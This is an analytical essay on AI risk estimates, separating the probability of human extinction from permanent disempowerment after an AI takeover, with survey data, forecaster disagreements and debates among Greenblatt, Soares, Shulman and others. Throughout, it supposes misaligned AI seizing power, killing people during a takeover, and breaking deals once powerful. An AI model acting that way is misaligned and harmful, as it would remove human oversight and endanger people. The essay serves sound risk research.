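The different deadlines also affect comparisons with Hubinger, who put the chance of everyone being dead within a decade at more than 10%. Greenblatt's figures imply that Shlegeris's estimate for that outcome is below 9%, even though Shlegeris thinks a takeover is quite likely. If AI can cause extinction only by taking over, someone who accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover ends in extinction must put the probability of takeover above 40% to match Hubinger's estimate. If that chance is 90%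 instead, a takeover probability just over 11% is enough.

### Buterin's pair of figures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the podcast Doom Debates that his p(doom) was about 12%, and that he thought the chance of human extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. If he meant extinction caused by AI, and counts it as doom, then extinction by 2050 accounts for at least three quarters of his p(doom). That leaves at most 3 percentage points for later extinction and bad futures in which people survive, combined.

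A commenter who calculated this share thought it far too high. The commenter put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%, so extinction by that date made up only a sixth of the total. The commenter's p(doom) is five times Buterin's, but their estimates of extinction by 2050 are nearly the same.

The commenter also compared Buterin with Christiano. In his 2023 list, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance of an irreversibly spoiled future, so mass death accounted for at most 43% of the spoiled futures, and extinction for less. The comparison is rough because Christiano counted ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, while Buterin used a calendar date. If such AI arrived in 2045 and killed the last human in 2054, the extinction would fall within Christiano's ten years but after Buterin's date.

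### How a low p(doom) can hide a high chance of catastrophe

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90 to 98% chance of existential catastrophe. A forecaster might give 20% to extinction and other horrible fates, and 75% to a future in which AIs take nearly the whole reachable universe and leave people a comfortable life in the Solar System. Many people wouldn't call the second outcome doom, but it can be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Counting it as one brings the chance of existential catastrophe to 95%, which leaves 5% for futures in which humanity keeps most of what it could have had.

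Nesov thinks the ambiguity of "doom" is useful to both optimists and pessimists. An optimist can give a low p(doom), which is fairly easy to defend, and let listeners assume that humanity will probably keep control of its future. A pessimist can give a very high p(doom) while putting extinction at only about 50%, because the rest covers futures in which people survive with less than they might have had. Neither has to lie, since each can switch to another meaning of the word when someone objects.

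Nesov recommends dropping the word "doom" and stating how likely permanent disempowerment is. Giving probabilities for both extinction and existential catastrophe also shows roughly how likely someone thinks disempowerment is. Without this information, only extreme estimates are clear, such as a 95% chance of extinction or a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, because both leave little room for disempowerment. As an example of an unclear estimate, Nesov cites Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put his "x-risk" at between 0 and 10%. That figure is ordinary if Mann meant extinction, but unusually optimistic if he meant existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

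Several readers disputed Nesov's use of Bostrom's definition. One argued that people judge the future against the present, so it is absurd to put a prosperous humanity that never gets other galaxies in the same class as the violent death of everyone. This is a good reason not to call both "doom", but it doesn't refute Nesov's arithmetic, which shows only that the two classes can differ enormously in probability.

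Another reader argued that an AI that chose to leave people the Solar System would probably share some of our values, and might do something worthwhile with everything else. If so, much of the 75% in the example might not be a catastrophe.

The readers also set different thresholds for catastrophe. One counts a future as catastrophic only if humanity loses more than about 99.999% of its potential. Nesov estimates that 4 billion galaxies are reachable, so people could lose 99.999% of them and still have 40,000. Keeping only the Solar System would be a catastrophe by this standard, unless the AIs made good use of what they took.

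Nesov later accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that few people would count slight disempowerment, in which people keep a large part of the universe, as doom. A pessimist can therefore inflate a p(doom) less than Nesov first suggested. His point about optimists is stronger, because many people do leave comfortable disempowerment out of their p(doom).

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

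All of these calculations start from guesses. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should give such estimates no weight in their decisions, because there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and none of them works for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash from the records of similar drivers, but no such records exist for superintelligences. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out how much rarer larger ones are, and know roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies will behave or what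 goals future machines will have. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary forecasting record, even a good one, doesn't show skill with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would give a one-in-a-million danger a probability 10,000 times too high. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they would need on the order of a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of the better Brier score, a common measure based on the squared error of each forecast.

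The figure of a trillion depends heavily on how the test is set up. A rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 forecasts would be enough if both people forecast the same events, and about 1,000 if all those events had true probabilities below 1%. So a determined researcher could identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks. But no one would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and the test would not show whether skill at predicting wars or elections carries over to predicting extinction.

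Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment to the cause.

Some forecasters acknowledge that their estimates are rough. In his September statement, Christiano describes his numbers as a way to communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is, not as the output of a model. Hinton has called such estimates wild guesses. He has put his p(doom) above 50% on his own judgement and at 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can simply be researchers' shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

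Because of this objection, none of these figures can be treated as a measurement. It would be silly to argue over whether Greenblatt's calculation yields 22.5% or 25%, or to prefer one person's 9% to another's 12%. But even in a guess, a wider outcome must be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes. If somebody gives extinction a higher probability than the death of most people, we can tell without any data that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

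Separating the steps also helps show where people disagree. Greenblatt's 85% and the commenter's 10 to 15% are both guesses, but the gap shows that the two disagree about whether an AI would have any motive to spare people. Arguments about training, trade and alien buyers bear on that question much more than on whether a takeover will happen.

Better forecasting wouldn't remove the need to name the outcome. Even someone who could simulate the future atom by atom would have to decide whether a thousand survivors on a space station counted as doom before reporting the probability of doom.

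The lack of evidence doesn't favour low estimates either. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, the same is true of one in a million, so sceptics who call the danger negligible need to explain their estimate too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers asked why governments shouldn't also require policies to work well if the risk is high.

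## What surveys measured when they joined extinction and disempowerment

The best-known survey of AI researchers combined extinction and disempowerment in one outcome, so its results don't show how much of the probability belongs to each. Once an anonymous survey has closed, nobody can ask the respondents what they meant, so readers have only the wording to go on.

### The question that AI Impacts asked

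In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences, 15% of those it contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It wrote three versions of the question, which named different causes or deadlines, and gave each respondent one at random.

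| What would cause the outcome | Deadline | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version of the question, 41% to 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

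None of these figures is a probability of extinction alone. If the respondents were consistent, their median for extinction in the first version would be at most 5% and could be far lower.

The 5% isn't an upper limit for every kind of disempowerment, because the question covers only disempowerment that is "similarly" permanent and severe. Someone who expected AIs to run the world while people lived comfortably might not have counted that future. The first and third versions also cover extinction without a takeover, for instance if terrorists used AI to design a disease.

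The second version should not have had a higher median than the first. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it too, so the second version describes a narrower event. No respondent contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations, and asked another group how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its event was more specific.

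The medians exaggerate the difference, though. The 51% who answered 10% or more must have been given the second version, because no other version had a median that high. If two in every hundred respondents to that version had answered below 10% instead, its median would have fallen below 10%. Its mean was only about a fifth higher than the first version's. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, because AI Impacts had found the same pattern in a smaller survey in 2022.

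Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that framing questions this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the result doesn't depend on one wording. Every respondent also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was again 5%.

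This is good evidence against the idea that a single odd phrase produced the result, but it doesn't help to separate extinction from disempowerment. Because the medians are so similar, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" probability refers to one or the other. The means are less similar, at 9% for the "extremely bad" category and 14 to 19% for the three versions above. Some respondents may have considered permanent disempowerment bad but not extremely bad, or given lower numbers because the categories had to add up to 100%.

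Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues calculated that respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116.

### The same words put to other groups

Two studies in 2026 reused the first version of the question. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the exact question to 241 AI language models from 33 developers on 6 November. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

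The models' agreement isn't evidence that 10% is right. Kauk warns that their answers probably echo their training data, which may include published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk also asked each model which of four listed causes was most likely, and 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI. The study therefore distinguished between causes but not between extinction and disempowerment, and loss of control could lead to either.

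The other study took place at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analysed the answers of 89 people who completed a questionnaire both before and after the talk. Its question added the condition that "companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and respondents chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

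These figures are far above the researchers' 5%, but, as Kestin and Soares note, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the danger, the added condition excluded futures in which governments step in, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

Soares's talk was about extinction, but the question was about extinction or disempowerment. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved upward. Some of them may have come to believe that everyone would die, and others only that people would lose control. In the same questionnaire, agreement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. That question was about extinction alone, but it didn't measure how likely people thought extinction was, since a person can think a risk deserves attention without thinking it likely.

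### How specialists read the words

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading people in the field, surveyed those who planned to attend. They asked: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

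Unlike the AI Impacts question, this one has a deadline of 2100 and doesn't require disempowerment to be as severe as extinction. It also doesn't mention AI, so an answer could include the risk of a nuclear war unrelated to AI.

Several respondents explained what their answers covered. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans in their present form no longer existed. A third counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive, and excluded those in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species. A fourth found "disempowerment" hard to define, and asked how much control most of us have over our time even now.

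Suppose AIs run the world well and people live comfortably but can never take back control. The first respondent would probably count this as disempowerment and the third might not, but both their numbers went into the same median.

Asked where the field should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 respondents said preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It is unclear whether such a state counts as "permanent human disempowerment", because nearly everyone would have lost control of the future but a few humans would still have it. Respondents who worried about such a state could have included it in their 25% without expecting any AI to act against human wishes.

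Critics objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended essays by central figures in that group, and then presented the results as a consensus among the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees had voted for many of the most prominent essays, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who leads work on AI safety is likely to think AI is dangerous.

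The criticism is a strong reason not to treat 25% as the view of experts in general. It does less to weaken the evidence in the comments that the wording was ambiguous. If people who work on the subject read "disempowerment" in several ways, a broader sample would be unlikely to agree on one meaning.

The December 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had only 21 respondents, about 80% of whom did not count disempowerment as doom. They were forum readers who chose to answer, not a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie between 60% and 92%.

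The poll also asked for separate probabilities of mass death and of disempowerment without mass death. The median was 15% for each, the same as the median p(doom). Counting disempowerment as doom would therefore roughly double that figure, but at most seven people answered the question about disempowerment. One respondent gave 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it, so that person's p(doom) is 15% by the majority's definition and 75% if disempowerment counts.

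### Surveys of worry, policy and public opinion

Some surveys don't ask for a probability. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest number yet. Among other questions, they asked "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes this part of the work and answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

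This is consistent with AI Impacts' results. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86% of those who answered a question about concerns thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. An open question also avoids suggesting extinction to people who would not have thought of it. But it records only what comes to mind first, and someone's second worry could still be serious.

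Another survey of AI researchers, reported in November 2026, found that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is a view about policy, which people could hold because they fear extinction, a loss of control, cyberattacks or unemployment.

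In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News and asked about two outcomes separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. At least one in ten respondents therefore thought a loss of control was likely but did not think destruction was.

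These percentages are shares of people, so they can't be compared with the researchers' probabilities. If 53% of people call an event "somewhat likely", that doesn't mean its probability is 53%. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "extinction", and some people may have taken it to mean the ruin of society.

### Forecasters who gave separate answers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, estimated various risks. They gave separate estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humans within five years and for extinction, which the institute defined as a population below 5,000. The table gives their median forecasts of the chance that AI causes each by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also reports the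 figures for extinction.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 3% | 0.38% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. The experts' figures imply that about one catastrophe in four would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' slightly fewer than one in five. These ratios are rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

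The experts' estimate of extinction is eight times the superforecasters', and most of that gap comes from the first row, where the experts' figure is already nearly six times as high. Because the survey asked about mass death as well as extinction, the results show that the two groups disagree mainly about whether AI will cause mass death, and much less about whether anyone would survive it.

Neither question covered an AI takeover that killed nobody, so someone certain that AI would seize permanent control this way could consistently have answered 0% to both.

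The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%.

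Their definition of existential catastrophe is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers extinction and permanent collapse, meaning that for at least a million years either the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. It would include a future in which only a thousand people remained, living in a space station, but not one in which eight billion people lived comfortably under AI rule.

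The researchers then asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI, and a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group's figure was only a third higher than the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times higher on the earlier question. The gap halved from about 20 percentage points to 10.

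The two groups did come closer, but the researchers had changed both the outcomes and the period. They found that the concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the thousand years. One of the researchers later wrote that a very large gap remained when they tried a less extreme alternative to existential catastrophe. Much of the narrowing may therefore have come from the longer period.

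The wider set also includes outcomes much milder than extinction, though not comfortable disempowerment. Afghanistan already scores well below 4 in international surveys that use a similar scale. 80,000 Hours summarised the sceptics' answer as a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes", which readers could easily take for a forecast of mass death.

A separate question in the study comes closer to disempowerment. Participants estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, although both groups gave about a 90% chance of AI surpassing people at most economically useful mental work by 2100.

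If the typical member of the concerned group expects AI to be in charge by 2045 but gives only a 20% chance of extinction or collapse by 2100, that person must think people could well survive without being in charge. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would see displacement as bad. People might willingly hand power to AIs that serve them well, so even this question doesn't measure whether people will be permanently disempowered against their wishes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that the study's definition of "AI takeover" may similarly not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

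Superforecasters gave lower probabilities of extinction than experts did, but they aren't always the less worried group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

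Comparisons between surveys can go wrong in the same way. Attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A later survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, had higher estimates, but a commenter pointed out that it also covered catastrophes that happen after 2100 or leave people alive. The commenter doubted that this broader scope explained the whole difference, but nobody could check without separate figures.

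### Questions that would separate the outcomes

A survey could avoid most of these problems with six questions, each about one step or one outcome.

| Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|
| 1. How likely is a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100? | One probability |
| 2. If it happens, what will have become of people 100 years later? | Three probabilities adding to 100%: no human is alive; some are alive, but the AI killed more than half of humanity; some are alive, and it killed half or fewer |
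| 3. If anyone is alive then, how likely is it that people will never regain control of their future? | One probability |
| 4. If anyone is alive then, how likely is it that most of them are in a state they would reasonably rate below dying? | One probability |
| 5. If a takeover happens, how likely is it that most biological life on Earth ends within 100 years? | One probability |
| 6. If no takeover happens by 2100, how likely is it that AI has still caused extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers? | Four probabilities adding to 100%, including "none of these" |

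The last question is there because people could kill everyone with AI's help, or lose control gradually without any AI seizing it. It includes collapse because Sienicki and Sienicki treat the permanent loss of civilization as a third endpoint, distinct from extinction and disempowerment.

Suppose a respondent puts the chance of a takeover at 20%, the chance that a takeover kills everyone at 25%, and the chance that any survivors never regain control at 90%. If there is no takeover, they put the chance of extinction at 1%, permanent loss of control at 5% and collapse at zero. Their overall chance of extinction is then 20% × 25% + 80% × 1%, or about 6%. Their chance that people survive but permanently lose control is 20% × 75% × 90% + 80% × 5%, or 17.5%. This person might answer 23% to AI Impacts' first question, or only 6% if they expected disempowerment to be comfortable.

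The survey would also have to specify whether uploaded or frozen people count as alive, and whether humans have lost control if a human dictator rules through AI.

The answer format also affects the results. The lowest range that Kestin and Soares offered was "Under 5%", so someone who put the risk at 4% and someone who put it at one in a million would have ticked the same box. A blank space for any number would avoid this, but the numbers people write depend heavily on what they see beside it. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two ways of asking, and were much lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. Surveys should therefore show every respondent the same examples, or none.

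Splitting an outcome into parts can raise the total probability people give it, because they tend to give more probability to possibilities that a question lists. To measure this effect, the researchers could randomly assign half of the respondents to the six questions and half to the old joint question. If the first group's combined figure were much higher, part of the difference between past surveys could come from how many outcomes they listed.

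## What depends on the difference between dying and losing control

Separate estimates of extinction and disempowerment are useful only if they would change what someone does or says. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that, on typical worldviews, people probably shouldn't act very differently if extinction after a takeover is 90% likely rather than 10%. Shulman thinks the difference between dying and losing control matters a great deal to most people, and therefore to anyone who tries to warn them.

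### Why a takeover may be unacceptable either way

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gave a roughly 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He hadn't thought about the figure much, because he considers even 10% unacceptably high. He also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilization, and a takeover could prevent that without killing anyone. In the same discussion, Greenblatt endorsed the view that a takeover is obviously bad and frightening whether or not the AIs kill everybody.

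Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. If a takeover would kill 90% of people on average, the measure saves about 72 million lives in expectation. If a takeover would kill 25%, it saves about 20 million. A government would have good reason to adopt the measure in either case, unless it was extraordinarily expensive.

Soares also thinks the distinction matters little, but for a different reason. He cares mostly about what happens to the universe over billions of years, and an AI that left people a single star would take nearly as much of it as one that killed them. He told Christiano that he hadn't tried hard to work out whether people would end up dead, in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer, because the answer matters little compared with the loss of everything else. He still thinks the deaths matter, and in their book's supplement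 he and Yudkowsky call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right".

Greenblatt's advice is less convincing when preventing a takeover would itself lead to many deaths. One reader of MIRI's plans is reluctant to stop AI development because they expect AI to be very good for people now alive. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, and that delaying it by a year would lower the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. The delay would lead to 30 million deaths that the superintelligence could have prevented. It would save an expected 72 million lives if a takeover killed 90% of people, but only 20 million if it killed 25%. Someone who wanted only to save as many lives as possible would support the delay in the first case and oppose it in the second. These figures are invented, apart from the number of deaths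 each year, and a delay that cut the risk by two points would save more lives than it lost in both cases. But the number of people a takeover is expected to kill can still affect a decision, even if everyone agrees that a takeover would be terrible.

### How two people could value the same outcomes

Shulman told Soares that most people care far more about whether AI will kill them and their loved ones than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares agreed that many people say they feel this way, but guessed that they would change their minds on reflection.

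Numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Dana counts only what happens to people now alive, while Emil counts everyone who could ever live, including artificial minds. Both give 100 points to a future in which people keep control and AI serves them well, and zero to extinction. The other scores are assumptions, and Emil's also depend on the assumption that an AI in charge would do nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

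| Outcome | Dana's score | Emil's score |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control, and AI serves them well | 100 | 100 |
| AI rules, but people live comfortably in the Solar System | 90 | Just above 0 |
| AI kills everyone | 0 | 0 |
| AI keeps everyone now alive in misery but creates no other victims | −100 | Just below 0 |
| AI kills everyone and fills the universe with suffering minds | 0 | −100 |

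Suppose Dana and Emil could lower the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points. Emil would gain about ten points whether a takeover would mean extinction or comfortable disempowerment. Dana would gain ten points if it would mean extinction, but only one if it would leave people comfortable. So Dana needs to know what a takeover would lead to before deciding how much to give up to prevent it, while Emil can decide almost without knowing.

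Now suppose a takeover is certain, and they could make extinction ten percentage points less likely and comfortable survival ten points more likely. That would be worth nine points to Dana and almost nothing to Emil.

Few people would fully accept either set of scores. Dana doesn't mind a universe full of suffering as long as nobody now alive is in it, and Emil sees hardly any difference between a painless death for eight billion people and their lifelong torment. A parent who worries mainly about the next hundred years is closer to Dana. People who strongly value self-government might agree with Dana about whose lives count but give comfortable disempowerment 30 points instead of 90.

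Yudkowsky and Soares would also question whether the survivors would be comfortable. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, they imagine an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people come to resent it. In another scenario, the AI copies everyone into a computer and leaves them alone, and the first people to master the system become its permanent dictators. Neither scenario is meant as a prediction; both are illustrations. Even if the survivors were happy, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be "a waste of a universe" for them to live in a terrarium when humanity could have filled the stars with life.

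### Which measures depend on the outcome

Dana and Emil can both support preventing a takeover, because that would prevent everything that could follow from it. Other measures would make a takeover less deadly without stopping it, and their value depends on how people would otherwise die.

| Measure | Deaths while AI takes power | Deaths from industry afterwards | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
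| Preventing a takeover | Prevents them | Prevents them | Prevents it, unless people lose control gradually |
| Vaccines, air filters and protective equipment | Reduces them if the AI uses disease | No effect | Little effect |
| Shelters with their own food and power | Reduces them | Delays them at most | Little effect |
| Deals with AIs | Prevents them if the AI accepts and keeps its word | The same | The same |
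| Training AIs to have slight concern for people | Little effect | May prevent them | No effect |

Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average if industry doesn't cause extinction, and notes that some measures could reduce such deaths even if AI eventually took over. If better defences against disease prevented a fifth of those deaths, they would save more than 300 million people on average in a takeover. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone by one means or another would dismiss this benefit, but could still want the defences because they also protect against natural diseases and human terrorists.

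Shelters could help people survive a war or a pandemic, but would only delay deaths from waste heat.

Deals could prevent the takeover itself, especially if the AI is impatient. Suppose an AI values a reward half as much for every year it has to wait, and thinks it has a 40% chance of succeeding at a takeover that would take three years. The wait cuts the value of the prize to an eighth, and the risk of failure cuts it to 5%, so the AI would do better to accept a guaranteed 6% of the prize today. But Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about promises still applies if the AI could later become powerful enough to seize the rest. A deal is safest for people if the AI has to do its part first, for instance by revealing a plot or helping to make its successors safe, though the AI would then have to trust people to do theirs.

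Dana and Emil disagree most about training AIs to have slight concern for people. This could save nearly everyone Dana cares about from being killed by the AIs' industry. Emil gains almost nothing from it, and would lose a point for every percentage point it added to the chance of a universe full of suffering. Greenblatt thinks that much stronger concern, enough to make keeping people alive one of an AI's main priorities, could also greatly reduce deaths during the takeover.

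Some people object to any planning for survival under AI rule. A commenter on Soares's post called hopes of rescue by aliens a Hail Mary, a desperate last resort that hardly depends on what anyone does now. That criticism of relying on aliens is fair, but it doesn't apply to vaccines or shelters, which people can make themselves. Those measures would be a mistake only if they took money or attention from preventing a takeover.

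### Shulman and Soares on honest warnings

The discussion under Soares's 2023 post turned into an argument about honesty. Soares said he was only answering people who wondered why an indifferent AI would kill them. Shulman replied that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that many people took Soares to be saying the same. Shulman argued that if survival without power was quite likely, such warnings would be "deceptive rhetoric", because they would frighten people who cared mainly about their own lives into supporting what Soares wanted out of concern for the future of the galaxies.

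Shulman worried that Soares might have come to accept a claim because it was convenient, and checked it less carefully than he would an inconvenient one. He did not accuse Soares of lying. He compared the case to that of climate activists, who he said should not falsely claim that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans.

Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that every plausible future he knew of for humanity after such a takeover included something he would squarely call death. He accepted that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on, confined to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He saw no need for a caveat about exotic possibilities such as revival by aliens, pointing out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife and still warn their friends about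 lethal dangers without mentioning it.

After this clarification, Shulman said that his objections were about the facts. He thought people might well survive with a small share of the resources, and that they wouldn't necessarily be confined to the Solar System or short of technology.

Soares's answer clears him of saying one thing while believing another. It addresses Shulman's worry about checking less well, because Soares conceded that he had given these questions limited attention and told Christiano that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity. Another commenter complained that Soares had switched from arguing that AI would definitely kill us to arguing that the outcome would be bad even if it didn't. Nesov objects to a similar switch in talk of "doom". One reader of the discussion had assumed that researchers put the probability of extinction after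 a takeover above 90%, and was surprised to learn that extinction wasn't the consensus forecast.

A similar argument followed in 2024, when MIRI published its communications strategy. MIRI wanted policymakers to understand that misaligned AI more intelligent than people "will kill everyone, including their children", because it thought milder language would produce only weak laws. One critic doubted that MIRI's leaders put the chance of literally everyone dying above 75%, and thought the wording was honest only if they did. Someone at MIRI replied that they personally wouldn't use such confident language if they thought there was even a 10% chance of people surviving in some small corner of the universe. They thought the chance was much lower, but said that if they changed their mind, they would want MIRI to change its message, even if that made it less punchy.

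By that standard, whether a warning is honest depends on the speaker's own estimates. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover can't honestly predict that everyone will die. But someone who expects extinction would also mislead people by talking only about a loss of control. Soares made this complaint to Greenberg (2025) in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, arguing that many other experts play down their fears in public because they don't want to sound crazy.

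### What the best-known statements commit people to

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement doesn't give a probability or mention AI taking control, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely or worrying mainly about terrorists using AI.

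The statement doesn't mention disempowerment either. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), director Dan Hendrycks listed disempowerment with misinformation and malicious use among the "immediate" risks, and treated the threat to human existence as a future one. The release also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, which is a broader worry than extinction because people could lose their future without dying.

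The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, lists a broader range of concerns, from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through losses of freedom and control, to "even potential human extinction". The statement itself, which names no outcome, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

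People can therefore sign for different reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers to a significant chance of extinction, while the actor Stephen Fry objects to a power that people could not understand or control. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures, but that total doesn't show how many signatories expect to die from superintelligence.

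The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives one outcome, without exceptions. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. They say that they are not exaggerating, but that the situation is not hopeless because people can still prevent anyone from building it. The title's claim is conditional, so a person could fully accept it and still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to stop the technology in time.

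In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares gave a slightly softer version, calling the death of literally everybody "the most likely outcome". He added that he wasn't claiming every possible AI would kill us. He said a very lazy one might not, but companies wouldn't want to sell it. But he told Greenberg that one of the most common misunderstandings of his view is that he sees a tiny risk that deserves a lot of attention.

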